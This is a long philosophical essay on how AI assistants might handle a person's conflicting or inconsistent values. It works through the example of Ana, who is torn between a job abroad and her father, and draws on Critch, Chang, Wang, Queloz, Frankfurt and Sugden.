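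Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, is relevant, but the work Kulveit and Hadshar know of usually assumes a shared picture of the world and pays too little attention to preferences that change and to parties with limited ability to reason. The parts could also trade in a market. Ana's ambition, for example, might give way on this job in return for a bigger say over the next one. Kulveit and Hadshar expect markets to be part of the solution, but they suggest that the natural currency among parts of a mind would be computation. Parts with values that are simple to compute, such as "earn more", would then get more from the same amount of computation than parts with values like "be a good daughter", which would be under pressure to simplify. The parts might also collude, so the market would need rules and someone to enforce them.

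### Critch's theorem

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the mathematician Andrew Critch studies a machine that serves two people with different utility functions and different beliefs. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. Critch proves that such a policy must use each person's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that person. It must also shift the weight it gives to their utilities over time, towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes.

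*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy. No fixed weighting of their utilities would produce it.

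Suppose Ana's care and her ambition start with equal weights, but her care puts the chance of her father falling ill this winter at 80%, while her ambition puts it at 20%. If he stays well, the weights of care and ambition shift to a ratio of 1 to 4. After a second healthy winter with the same forecasts, the ratio is 1 to 16. Ana loves her father as much as ever, but the machine now gives little weight to her care for him because it came with less accurate forecasts. Kulveit and Hadshar accept the theorem as a partial solution but call it "somewhat cruel". They add that parts with simple values would have more capacity for predicting the world, and so would tend to gain weight.

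This objection doesn't apply to their own toy model, because its parts share one model of the world. Critch shows that when the parts have the same beliefs, the weights never shift and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum. The cruelty appears only if the parts have different beliefs, as an anxious part of a person well might.

The theorem does not determine the initial weights, whether or not the parties share beliefs. Critch notes that serving one player and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, though no nation would agree to it. All three of Ana's options are also Pareto optimal. Critch's argument for shifting the weights also relies on two parties accepting a bet in advance because each expects to gain. Ana's parts never agreed to such a bet, and unlike two countries, they cannot reject the deal and build separate machines.

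### Agents made of agents

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, argues that researchers lack the mathematics for such problems. Companies consist of departments and departments of people, and it is often useful to treat more than one of these levels as an agent. He wants a theory that:

- describes the whole and its parts with the same type of mathematical object;
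- represents goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal;
- is rich enough for real situations, such as a whole that gains power at its parts' expense.

Kulveit hoped for a theory that would do for agents made up of smaller agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. Such a theory could describe the difference between a person who suppresses many of their own motives, an "internal dictatorship", and a person who is kind to their parts. He did not yet have this theory, and said he could not even satisfactorily explain what distinguishes a higher-level agent from a mere group.

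A commenter worried that people in AI alignment rely too much on mathematics, since researchers in politics and psychology usually understand complex systems by combining several partial tools. Kulveit replied that specifying how values may change is a different kind of problem, because the specification has to hold up as systems become more intelligent. The commenter also asked whether aligning the agent at the top was still the main question. Kulveit answered that the higher level need not be the more powerful one, as with a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has much less agency than its members. Few people work on such questions. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on a wider programme that includes Kulveit's work.

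*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) offers a theory that meets the first of these requirements. The theory represents every agent, whether a whole or a part, as a probability distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent favours. It combines the parts by multiplying their distributions together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling the result so the probabilities add up to 1. A part benefits if the combined distribution does better by that part's standards than the part's own distribution would.

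With only two possible outcomes, when two parts that differ combine, one can gain only if the other loses. With three or more outcomes, every part can gain, but for some sets of parts no choice of weights makes this happen. Lee and colleagues also prove that a whole can benefit from joining a larger group while one of its own parts loses. Ana might be better off overall under a family agreement that left her ambition worse off, and an assistant that looked only at Ana as a whole would miss this.

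Her own three parts turn out to be incompatible by this measure. Suppose that each part, acting alone, would choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.2, and that the parts combine with equal weights:

| Part | Its expected score acting alone | Its expected score when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Ambition | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Rest | 8.2 | 6.3 |

All three lose, and different weights would not help, because no distribution over the three options gives both care and ambition as much as each would get alone. The measure compares every compromise with what a part would get if it had Ana's whole life to itself. A country or company that would do better alone can sometimes refuse to join a group, but Ana's care for her father cannot exist without the rest of her. A designer therefore shouldn't take these losses as a sign that she is badly put together and needs repair.

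## Conflicts between values that are not mistakes

Ana's care for her father may go on conflicting with her ambition however much she learns or reflects, and neither has to be a mistake. Her father's company and an interesting job are good in different ways, so more of one doesn't replace what she loses of the other. Value pluralists, of whom the philosopher Isaiah Berlin is the best known, think that many conflicts are like this. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, divides their view into four claims:

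- There are several distinct values, and they are not all forms of a single one.
- Some of them are incompatible, so people can realise one only at the expense of another. Truthfulness and kindness are an example, as are security and privacy.
- Many are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. There is also no general rule for settling conflicts between them, such as "honesty always comes first".
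- Truths about values need not fit together into a consistent system.

Most utilitarians reject the first claim because they measure everything by one value, such as the satisfaction of preferences. Kantians deny that moral duties ever truly conflict. If a person can't fulfil both of two apparent duties, they say, at least one was not really a duty. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) emphasises that Berlin thought there was no right way to weigh liberty against equality, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has found one yet.

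### Regret after the right choice

Williams (1965), in *Ethical consistency*, compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose Ana believes from one message that her father's operation is on Monday, and from another that it is on Tuesday. The conflict shows that she has made a mistake. When she checks the hospital's letter and reads "Tuesday", she drops the other belief without regret.

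Now suppose she has promised to be with her father for the operation and has promised her new employer to start work abroad in June. The hospital moves the operation to her first week. She decides that her father needs her more, and she may be right, but that doesn't show that her promise to the employer was never binding. She regrets breaking it, apologises and offers to make up the days. Queloz, following Williams, says the overruled claim survives as regret. Conflicts of desire are similar, since someone who stays in to sleep may still wish she had heard the concert.

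Regret is not conclusive evidence for pluralism. A utilitarian could say that regretting a broken promise is a useful habit because it makes people more reliable, even when breaking the promise was for the best. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that has been defeated. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that people may owe an apology after doing the right thing, and that some decisions would damage any sane person who had to make them. But it denies that either fact reveals a genuine dilemma, in which whatever the person does is wrong.

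The most useful part of Williams's argument survives these objections. An overruled value can still carry some weight, even if people can always avoid doing wrong. Ana may have done nothing wrong by staying for the operation, but she still owes her employer an apology because her employer didn't get something she had promised.

### Dilemmas without contradictory principles

A moral conflict can look like proof that a person's principles contradict each other:

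1. Ana ought to be with her father that week.
2. She ought to be at work abroad that week.
3. So she ought to be in both places.
4. People can do whatever they ought to do.
5. So she can be in both places, which is false.

Williams rejected the third step, which relies on agglomeration, the rule that two separate "oughts" combine into one. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, since if Ana ought to ring her father and ought to pay her rent, she surely ought to do both. Beirlaen would let two obligations combine only when the person can fulfil both. Others doubt that dilemmas exist because accepting them requires giving up plausible rules of logic, and *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) argues that an adequate moral theory must rule them out.

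In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that principles are consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them, according to the summary on PhilArchive. "Keep your promises" passes this test, because the hospital might not have moved the operation. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who ought to save each of two equally needy patients but can save only one. He isn't uncertain about anything, and the dilemma arises from a single consistent rule, "save your patients". Marcus thought that guilt could still be appropriate in such cases.

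Ana's concerns for her career, her father and a life without weekly flights also pass this test, because she could satisfy all three if her employer opened an office in her father's town. Her cyclic ranking of the options she actually has is still inconsistent in the technical sense, but an assistant could not conclude from the cycle that one of these values was false.

According to Queloz, a jackhammer operator would struggle to work as a concert pianist only because of how the world happens to be, but values such as liberty and equality may be in tension in any world. Someone who demanded as much as possible of both values might be demanding the impossible, but she could care about both and accept less of each without contradicting herself.

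### Equal, incomparable or on a par

When two values are incommensurable, some choices between options that involve them can still be easy. Ana has no unit for measuring her father's safety against a nicer office, but she would give up the office at once to save his life. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the same point by comparing the prevention of the Holocaust with a piece of cake.

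Two options are incomparable if no overall comparison between them is possible. In her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that another relation, parity, is possible. Options are on a par if they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and their overall value is similar. Her examples include becoming a physician or an architect, and living in the country or the city. Wang calls two options "incommensurable" whenever a person has a preferential gap between them, so the term covers both incomparability and parity.

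Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that two options are not equally good. It applies to the version of Ana whose preferences have a gap instead of a cycle:

1. Staying (A) is not better than moving (B), and moving is not better than staying.
2. Staying with an extra 500 euros is better than staying.
3. Staying with an extra 500 euros is not better than moving.
4. If staying and moving were equally good, anything better than staying would also be better than moving.
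5. So staying and moving are not equally good.

If Ana valued her two options equally, a small improvement to one of them would settle her choice. It doesn't, though a large enough sum probably would, so her indecision covers a range of improvements. The argument needs the fourth step, which somebody with cyclic preferences might not accept because she doesn't rank options transitively.

The argument doesn't show whether Ana's options are incomparable or on a par. Chang thinks the difference affects how people may choose. If two options are incomparable, people may pick one at random. If they are on a par, that fact never makes it permissible to toss a coin, although a lack of time might. Wang disagrees about small matters and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

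### Vagueness and ignorance

Some philosophers explain hard choices without parity or incomparability. Perhaps one of Ana's options is better, or the two are exactly equal, and she doesn't know which of these is true. The first and third steps of the argument would then be mistaken, because her failure to reach a verdict wouldn't mean that no verdict is correct.

Wang argues against the ignorance view with the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict every consequence. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student would still not know how the consequences compare in value. According to Wang, most philosophers who work on the subject reject the ignorance view.

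Alternatively, "better" may be vague, as "bald" is. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether moving is better than staying. On one version of this view, every way of making "better" precise would make one option better or the two equal, but nothing determines which way is correct.

These explanations imply different behaviour for an AI system:

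| Why Ana can't decide | Could more information settle it? | What her assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | In principle | Investigate, and recommend whichever option is more likely to be better |
| Vagueness | No | Ask her what "better" should mean here, or pick a meaning |
| Incomparability | No | Pick either option |
| Parity | No | Ask her to commit herself to one |

Chang would permit a coin toss in the first three cases. She compares a choice under uncertainty to a choice between two black boxes. This seems too permissive in the case of ignorance, because people can often look inside the boxes. Ana could ring her father's doctor, and the evidence she already has might favour one option.

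The assistant could not tell from her choices alone which explanation was correct, since all four can make a person waver. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) would let people say that they can't decide, as Benavoli and colleagues would. They model a person as having several priorities, each with its own consistent ranking. Strong priorities conflict when someone must choose between saving a thousand strangers and saving their mother. The same person may be indifferent between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag, because no priority has much to do with either. Someone forced to pick may answer arbitrarily in both cases. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), which studied decisions about allocating organs, also found signs that people sometimes choose at random largely to avoid a difficult decision.

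In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions a system needed to learn their preferences, even when the reports didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. They also note that such reports would not solve the problem of learning priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. If Ana wants to divide her holidays fairly between her father and her friends, her answer about this Christmas depends on what she did last Christmas, and a system that asks only about this Christmas won't learn this.

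An assistant could test for ignorance by giving Ana more information and seeing whether her answer became firmer. Parity, vagueness and incomparability would still look much alike. This may not matter for most practical purposes, because an assistant can reasonably ask her in each of those cases.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

Wang argues that AI agents cannot recognise hard choices because designers build them to optimise. Such an agent usually handles multiple objectives in one of two ways.

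The agent can combine the values into a weighted sum. With the earlier scores for Ana's career and her family (9 and 2 for moving, 2 and 9 for staying), equal weights produce a tie, which adding 500 euros to either option would break, and any other weights produce a winner. The agent must therefore always rank one option above the other or treat them as equal.

Otherwise, it can list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Staying and moving are both on this list. But if Ana had to choose between staying and a job in the next town that scored 9 for her career and 8.9 for her family, both would be Pareto optimal too, yet she would take the job immediately. The list doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from exact ties. Measuring how evenly an agent divides its probability between options doesn't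 help either, since an even split could come from a tie or from ignorance.

Large language models complicate the argument because a chatbot can call a choice hard and explain why. Wang replies that the chatbot is describing a decision without weighing options of its own. A chatbot might learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but Wang doubts that anyone could collect suitable data, because few respondents can tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Still, a rough prediction that Ana is torn may be good enough for an adviser.

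Some evidence suggests that current models settle value conflicts more decisively than people. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) gave people and leading AI models ten scenarios in which two values conflict, and compared the answers that stayed the same when the order of presentation changed. Human majorities ranged from 52% to 74%. In the scenarios where most of the models' answers matched the human majority, the share that matched was 87% to 99%. In three scenarios the models favoured the opposite value. One of these set honesty against equity, the pair on which people most often changed their answer with the order. Such changes are a better sign that a person feels torn than a split between people, who may each be sure of their answer.

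Wang sees three risks in systems that cannot recognise hard choices. Designers may be unable to align them with plural values, since no exact weights would be correct even if every ethicist agreed about the values. People may distrust an agent that finds no choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided without a struggle. And a system that learns from choices will mistake arbitrary picks for preferences. Replacing preferences with the norms of a social role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, would not remove the difficulty, because those norms can conflict too. Wang admits, however, that people have long used ordinary software with the same limitation. The risks are greater when a system has a broader range of tasks and less supervision.

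As a possible solution, Wang suggests giving an agent several models with slightly different weights and counting an option as preferred only if all of them favour it. Here are three models of Ana, assuming that 500 euros is worth 0.3 points:

| Weight on career | Moving | Staying | Staying with €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

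The models rank staying and moving differently, and they still do after the bonus, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. A bonus worth more than 1.4 points would make their rankings match. All the models would also rank the job in the next town above staying. This suggests that the limitation is specific to agents with a single scale of value, and that designers could build a better agent from the same parts.

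The proposal has two weaknesses. First, a designer has to set the range of weights, and if it ran from 0.4 to 0.49, all the models would favour staying and the agent would treat Ana's choice as easy. Second, a designer who believed there was one correct weight, but didn't know what it was, could build the same set of models, and the disagreement between them would then represent ignorance rather than a conflict between values. Wang insists on this distinction, but the agent's calculations would be the same either way.

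### Chang's design

Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices. In a passage that Wang quotes, she says that a machine facing one "should halt its processing and await human input". On Chang's theory, when reasons don't settle the choice between two options, a person can commit to one of them, and the commitment gives that person a new reason to choose it. The person would therefore do more than supply a missing fact.

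Chang leads a project at Oxford to put this into practice. According to *The Parity Model*, an article by Oxford's Faculty of Law, most AI systems are built on the assumption that one of any two options must be better or the two must be equal. Her team is developing tools that allow for a fourth relation, parity. In recruitment, for example, a system would rank candidates by the employer's criteria but flag a hard choice between two differently qualified people. The hiring committee would then decide which values mattered most, and its decision would also affect how the system handled later cases. The team is also making a prototype app that helps users work through the values at stake in a personal choice and consider what they can commit to. The project was planned as a one-year initiative with simplified models, so it can show at most that the idea is workable on a small scale.

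Wang objects that halting often defeats the purpose of automation. A self-driving car that handed every difficult trade-off to its passenger would be dangerous. Chang's design suits slow, rare and important decisions like Ana's.

Recruitment raises another difficulty, because the committee makes a commitment that mainly affects the candidates. Putting a human in the loop does not resolve this, since it leaves open which human should decide. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies parity to such situations and concludes that weighing the options becomes political when the people affected have different interests and unequal power.

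### Why a model cannot fill the gaps

A sufficiently knowledgeable AI system might be able to work out the answer to a hard choice from everything else it knew about values, but Queloz argues that this would be much harder than working out a missing fact.

Facts about the world support one another. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a grid of three rows and three columns contains exactly one x. If somebody knows that the x is not in the first row, the third row, or the third square of the second row, but loses the record of whether it is in the third column, he can work out that it is not. The same connections expose errors, as when a false alibi eventually contradicts something a detective knows. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has cited this "web of truth" as a reason language models might overcome gaps and errors in their training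 data.

If pluralists are right, truths about values have far fewer connections of this kind. If Ana should have put honesty before kindness when a friend showed her a manuscript, it doesn't follow that she should do so at her father's bedside. On their view, two value judgements can also conflict without either being false. A developer who filtered a model's data to make the values consistent could therefore be removing true judgements.

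Queloz considers Kaleido, a model trained to represent conflicting values. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant ones and estimates whether each of the rest supports or opposes the action. The results can remind people of considerations they had overlooked, but Queloz argues that the model can't rely on moral truths forming a unified whole to correct omissions in its data.

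The argument is about the limits of extrapolation, which matter less where a model has plenty of examples. English spelling is irregular too, but models spell well because they have seen the words. A model might likewise learn which considerations people find relevant in common situations, as Queloz accepts. The greater danger is in unusual situations, where a model might answer confidently based on a pattern that doesn't hold.

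Even if an assistant gave Ana a perfect list of considerations and told her that most of them favour moving, she would still have to decide whether to move. Queloz distinguishes asking "What should I do?" as a request for advice, which anyone might answer, from asking it while making up one's own mind. Ana may discover which considerations matter most to her only by deciding.

Queloz concedes that this would be true even if all values formed a harmonious system. Under pluralism, Ana has more to decide because the considerations settle less, but pluralism alone does not explain why the decision is hers.

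### Somebody still chooses

When Ana's values conflict and neither is mistaken, one option can still take effect by default if an AI system leaves the conflict unresolved. Suppose the employer wants an answer by Friday. If the assistant does nothing and Ana doesn't reply, the offer lapses and she stays with her father.

Spizzirri raises this point against systems that keep several objectives separate. To act, such a system has to choose one option, either by an implicit weighting, arbitrarily or by asking a human. Spizzirri objects to all three. A weighting brings back the common scale that pluralists deny, and an arbitrary choice leaves no basis for calling the system aligned. Asking a human every time is impractical, and what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose.

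The objection to asking is weak in Ana's case. She faces such a decision once in several years, so asking her is practical. Her assistant also does not have to infer from her answer what she ought to do, because the decision is about her own life and she makes it by answering.

A single choice doesn't require a common scale, either. If Ana moves, she has not fixed how much time with her father any future job is worth. A policy is different because it applies the same trade-off repeatedly. Wang describes research on rules for allocating donated livers. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital, so whoever sets the penalty decides how much extra urgency justifies a longer journey. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, identified those that others beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. An assistant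 that advised millions of people to put their careers first would also be applying a policy, even if each conversation looked like a separate piece of advice.

Arbitrary choices are sometimes right. If two patients are in equal danger and only one ambulance is free, a dispatch system should send it to one of them at once, because both could die while it waits for a human to decide. The values conflict as deeply here as they do for Ana, so whether an AI should settle a conflict depends on more than how deep it is. It also depends on facts such as whose life the decision concerns, how much time there is and who will answer for the result. In Ana's case, these facts favour leaving the decision to her.

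Choosing for Ana would also leave her hard choice unresolved. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation, which changes the person who deliberates. If an assistant tossed a coin and accepted the job, Ana would move without having come to prefer living there. Wang adds that no known AI system can revise its own objectives as people do, and that building one might be dangerous.

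If she decides to move, her assistant should be careful not to take that as evidence that she cares little about her father. If it did, it might stop mentioning his hospital appointments, even though he would still need somebody to take him and she would probably want help arranging it.

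## Reasons to leave contradictions in place

If Ana moves abroad and still cares about her father, she keeps a conflict she could end by caring less. The conflict may be nobody's mistake, but she might be happier without it, and she could ask an AI system to help her want only one thing. A defender of contradictions has to say what they are good for to show that Ana has a reason to refuse such help. One answer concerns which commitments are a person's own, another concerns how people discover that they are wrong, and a third concerns the freedom to change one's mind.

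### Wholeheartedness and ambivalence

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. Because the addict sides against the craving, Frankfurt treated it as a force other than the addict's own will. In later essays he called people wholehearted if they have settled which desires they stand behind, even if they still have cravings they reject. Ambivalent people stand behind two opposed desires at once, which Frankfurt regarded as a defect of the will that wholeheartedness would cure.

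On this account, Ana is wholehearted about quitting smoking, even while buying cigarettes, because she wishes she didn't want them. She is ambivalent about the job because she wants both to go and not to go, and after thinking about it she endorses both desires.

Two philosophers, Patricia Marino and Hili Razinsky, deny that ambivalence of this kind is a defect. Marino argues that it need not be irrational to value two things that could never exist together. Razinsky argues that an ambivalent person is not two people with one attitude each, because a single person holds both attitudes and holds them as opposed. Their views suggest the following argument:

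1. Ana's loyalty to her father and her ambition are both her own, since she has reflected on each and endorses it.
2. To become wholehearted about the job, she would have to stop standing behind one of them.
3. Giving up a commitment that one endorses is a loss by one's own standards.
4. So wholeheartedness would cost Ana something, which gives her a reason to stay ambivalent.

The loss can have practical effects. Suppose Ana moves, and a year later her employer lets staff work from anywhere for three months of the year. If she still stands behind her loyalty to her father, she will probably spend those months in his town. If she had resolved her ambivalence by caring less, she might overlook the chance to do so.

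Frankfurt's best objection is that a divided will is self-defeating. Just as someone with contradictory beliefs is bound to be wrong about something, Ana is bound to act against something she endorses, whatever she does about the job.

But at least one of the contradictory beliefs must be false, whereas Ana only has to make a sacrifice, which people do without being irrational. She would have to make the same sacrifice if her commitments were compatible in principle and clashed only because of the job's location. Ambivalence does harm her if it keeps her from deciding before the offer lapses, but she can accept or refuse in time while still torn.

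A defender of Frankfurt could reply that wholeheartedness doesn't require Ana to stop loving her father, only to decide where she stands. But if accepting the job is enough for that, she can be wholehearted and torn at the same time, and there is little left to disagree about. If she also has to disown her loyalty to him, it becomes like the addict's craving. Ringing him from abroad would then mean giving in to an urge instead of looking after him, which is the loss that defenders of ambivalence have in mind.

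The argument gives Ana a reason to keep both commitments, but other reasons could outweigh it, such as the misery of ten years of indecision. It also supports only the concerns behind her cycle of preferences, not the cycle itself, because she could keep her concern for her career, her father and her rest and still settle on one consistent ranking of staying, moving and commuting.

### Learning from a contradiction

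In the early 1740s, John Woolman, a young shop assistant in New Jersey, wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to. Woolman, the employer and the buyer were all Quakers, members of a Christian movement which taught that God's light was in everyone. Woolman told the other two that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity, but wrote the document anyway. He later refused to write others like it, and spent much of his life visiting Quaker slaveholders to talk about the contradiction.

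Others had noticed it before him. In 1688, four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested to their fellow Quakers that slavery broke the rule of treating others as you would want to be treated. The Quakers' regional assembly declined to rule on the matter. In 1758 it acted against members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it decided to expel those who would not free the people they held.

This history supports a different argument for leaving contradictions in place:

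1. People's principles and their practices can both be wrong, and people often can't tell in advance which of the two is at fault.
2. Noticing a gap between them is often what leads people to examine both.
3. Anyone who closes the gap early has to adjust one to fit the other before that examination, and may adjust the wrong one.
4. So there is a reason to leave such gaps open until people have had a chance to learn from them.

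The Quakers of 1688 could easily have resolved their contradiction the wrong way, by keeping their slaves, treating them kindly, and deciding that the rule required nothing more of a master. Some Quakers did think along these lines. An AI system that combined the community's preferences according to their strength, as Armstrong's procedure would, could well have settled on kind treatment as a compromise, because prominent members owned slaves and the system's designers might not have thought to include the slaves' preferences. Woolman would then have grown up in a community whose principles and practice matched.

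A system that always changed people's practice to match their aspirations, as Kazeev and Phan recommend, would have done better here. But it would have failed in a case from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in 1974. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery and sincerely believes this is wrong. He cannot bring himself to turn Jim in, and concludes that he is wicked. A system that helped Huck live up to his principles would have led him to return Jim to slavery.

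The main objection is that people can live with a contradiction for a lifetime and learn nothing from it. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal and called slavery a moral depravity, yet he held more than 600 people in slavery during his life and freed very few. His principles may even have protected the practice by letting him and his admirers think well of him. The Quakers did learn, but they took 88 years to get from the Germantown protest to the decision of 1776, and the people they held in slavery suffered because of the delay.

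Part of the objection can be answered, because the argument supports giving time only to people who use it to examine their contradictions. Jefferson needed a visit from someone like Woolman more than he needed time. Still, no amount of learning by slaveholders could justify the harm to the people they enslaved. A law freeing every slave in Pennsylvania in 1688 would have been better than waiting for their owners to work out what they believed, and the owners could have gone on examining their principles afterwards.

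The argument is therefore much stronger when the person who learns from a contradiction also bears most of the harm. Suppose Ana believes that children should look after their elderly parents themselves, but keeps applying for jobs in other countries. She may realize from her applications that the principle is too strict, since a good carer and frequent visits might serve her father just as well. Or she may realize, because she holds the principle, that she is running away from him. An assistant that made her consistent right away would have to guess which of these was true. Her father would bear some of the harm if she took longer to find out, but unlike the people Jefferson enslaved, he can tell her what he thinks and she is likely to listen.

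This argument gives Ana no reason to keep the gap once she has learned what she can from it. This differs from the case for ambivalence, in which the two commitments matter to her for their own sake.

### The opportunity criterion

People may also value acting on a preference that they know to be arbitrary. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, imagines going into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He wants something cold but dislikes sweet drinks, and after some hesitation he buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would not have bought one. He is still glad that he could have the drink when he wanted it. Such unstable preferences are common. In experiments that Sugden cites, people given the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes chose differently about a quarter of the time.

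People's preferences can depend on the height of the shelf a product is on, so *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposed judging policies by people's opportunities rather than by their preferences. By this criterion, adding options never makes a person worse off, even if their preferences are inconsistent.

To state this formally, Sugden considers all the rankings that a person might act on, depending on mood or circumstances. He calls these potential preferences. Option w weakly dominates option v, written w ≥* v, if every potential preference ranks w at least as high as v. He then extends dominance from options to sets of options:

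R ≥* S if and only if, for every v in S, there is some w in R such that w ≥* v.

If R contains everything in S, then R ≥* S, because each option in S is also in R and every option weakly dominates itself. For example, adding commuting to a choice between staying and moving cannot make the set worse for Ana. Adding "stay, but 300 euros poorer" makes the set neither better nor worse, since no potential preference would favour that over plain staying.

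The rule assumes that each potential preference is complete and transitive. This fits Ana if she ranks her options differently in different moods, just as the three relatives who vote on them each rank them differently. If she holds all three of her cyclic preferences at once, she has no best option among the three, and she might stay when commuting is available even though she prefers moving to staying. But she could still have chosen to move. In his later work, Sugden states the criterion without relying on preferences.

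### Joe's lottery ticket

Choices over time are harder, because someone who is free to change their mind can lose money by doing so. Sugden's example is Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. Joe takes risks when he is unhappy and avoids them when he is happy, and at each stage he is equally likely to be in either mood. He is unhappy when he first sees the ticket.

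In Sugden's example, not buying the ticket has a utility of 0 in both of Joe's moods, and buying it and then selling it back has a utility of −1 in both. Keeping the ticket has a utility of 2 by unhappy Joe's standards and −2 by happy Joe's. If Joe is free to do as he likes, he buys the ticket now and has a 50% chance of selling it later.

| What Joe may do | Expected utility, judged when unhappy | Expected utility, judged when happy |
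|---|---|---|
| Buy, and sell back later | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Buy, but not sell back | 2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Joe never ranks full freedom first. When he is unhappy he would like to ban selling, and when he is happy he would like to ban buying. No weighted average of his two utilities ranks full freedom first either. Meta-preferences don't help, because if Joe identifies with one of his moods, he has to treat what he does in the other as weakness of will, and so he disowns either the buying or the selling.

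Sugden nevertheless thinks Joe can reasonably value full freedom most. He defends this by defining Joe differently, as simply the man who acts over time. Joe wanted to buy the ticket, so he bought it, and later he wanted to sell it, so he sold it. He can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both actions as his own.

The formal rule gives the same result if we apply it one stage at a time. Let x be not buying, y losing £2, and z keeping the ticket. With full freedom, Joe chooses between {x} and {y, z}, where each set contains the options he will have later. Without the right to sell, he chooses between {x} and {z}. Full freedom ranks higher because {y, z} adds to {z} an option that Joe might prefer. A ban on buying leaves only {x}, which ranks last.

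Sugden calls somebody who thinks of their life in this way a responsible person, meaning one who owns past, present and future choices alike. The argument from freedom can now be set out in full:

1. Ana doesn't know what she will want in a year, and it may be inconsistent with what she wants now.
2. She regards whatever she will choose then as her own choice.
3. A larger set of options allows her to act on whatever she then wants.
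4. So a larger set is never worse for her, and she doesn't have to become consistent to benefit from it.

*Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden's reply to the economist Christian Schubert, explains the second premise by describing a person as delegating future decisions to her future self, who may think hard or act on a whim. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* compares the criterion to advice about a pension. A 30-year-old can see that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether she will spend it at 75 on a cruise, on care or on stray dogs. Sugden also rejects the idea, central to Frankfurt's account, that people are autonomous because they endorse their own desires. For him, autonomy is a person's sense of being in control of what she does.

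A responsible Ana could pay the relocation agency its 300 euros without embarrassment, because she wanted each change when she paid for it. *The responsibility criterion* (Sugden, 2003) models an economy in which rational traders compete for profits like the agency's. If several agencies competed for Ana's business, the price of each change would fall towards the cost of arranging it, and she could change her mind quite cheaply.

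Sugden designed the criterion for judging markets and public policy, not AI assistants. A shop can do its job by stocking both apples and cake, but people also expect an assistant to give advice. The criterion is more useful as a warning to designers not to remove a user's options in order to make the user consistent.

### People who want fewer options

The most direct objection is that people sometimes want to restrict their own choices. Schubert (2015), in a paper also called *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, argues that the responsible person is an unconvincing role model because they respond to uncertainty about their future preferences by rejecting all self-constraint. Mitrouchev, in *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, illustrates the difficulty with Sugden's example of Jane, who can eat either fruit or cake today and would like only fruit to be available tomorrow.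 By the opportunity criterion, she is better off with cake available on both days. But if her choices matter because they are hers, her choice to do without cake tomorrow should matter too.

Sugden now accepts that the criterion may need amending for people who want outside constraints, for instance against harmful and addictive products. He also admits that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting that people often recognise their own lack of self-control. But he maintains that these cases are exceptions, and that most people with inconsistent preferences do not want anyone to stop them from acting on those preferences.

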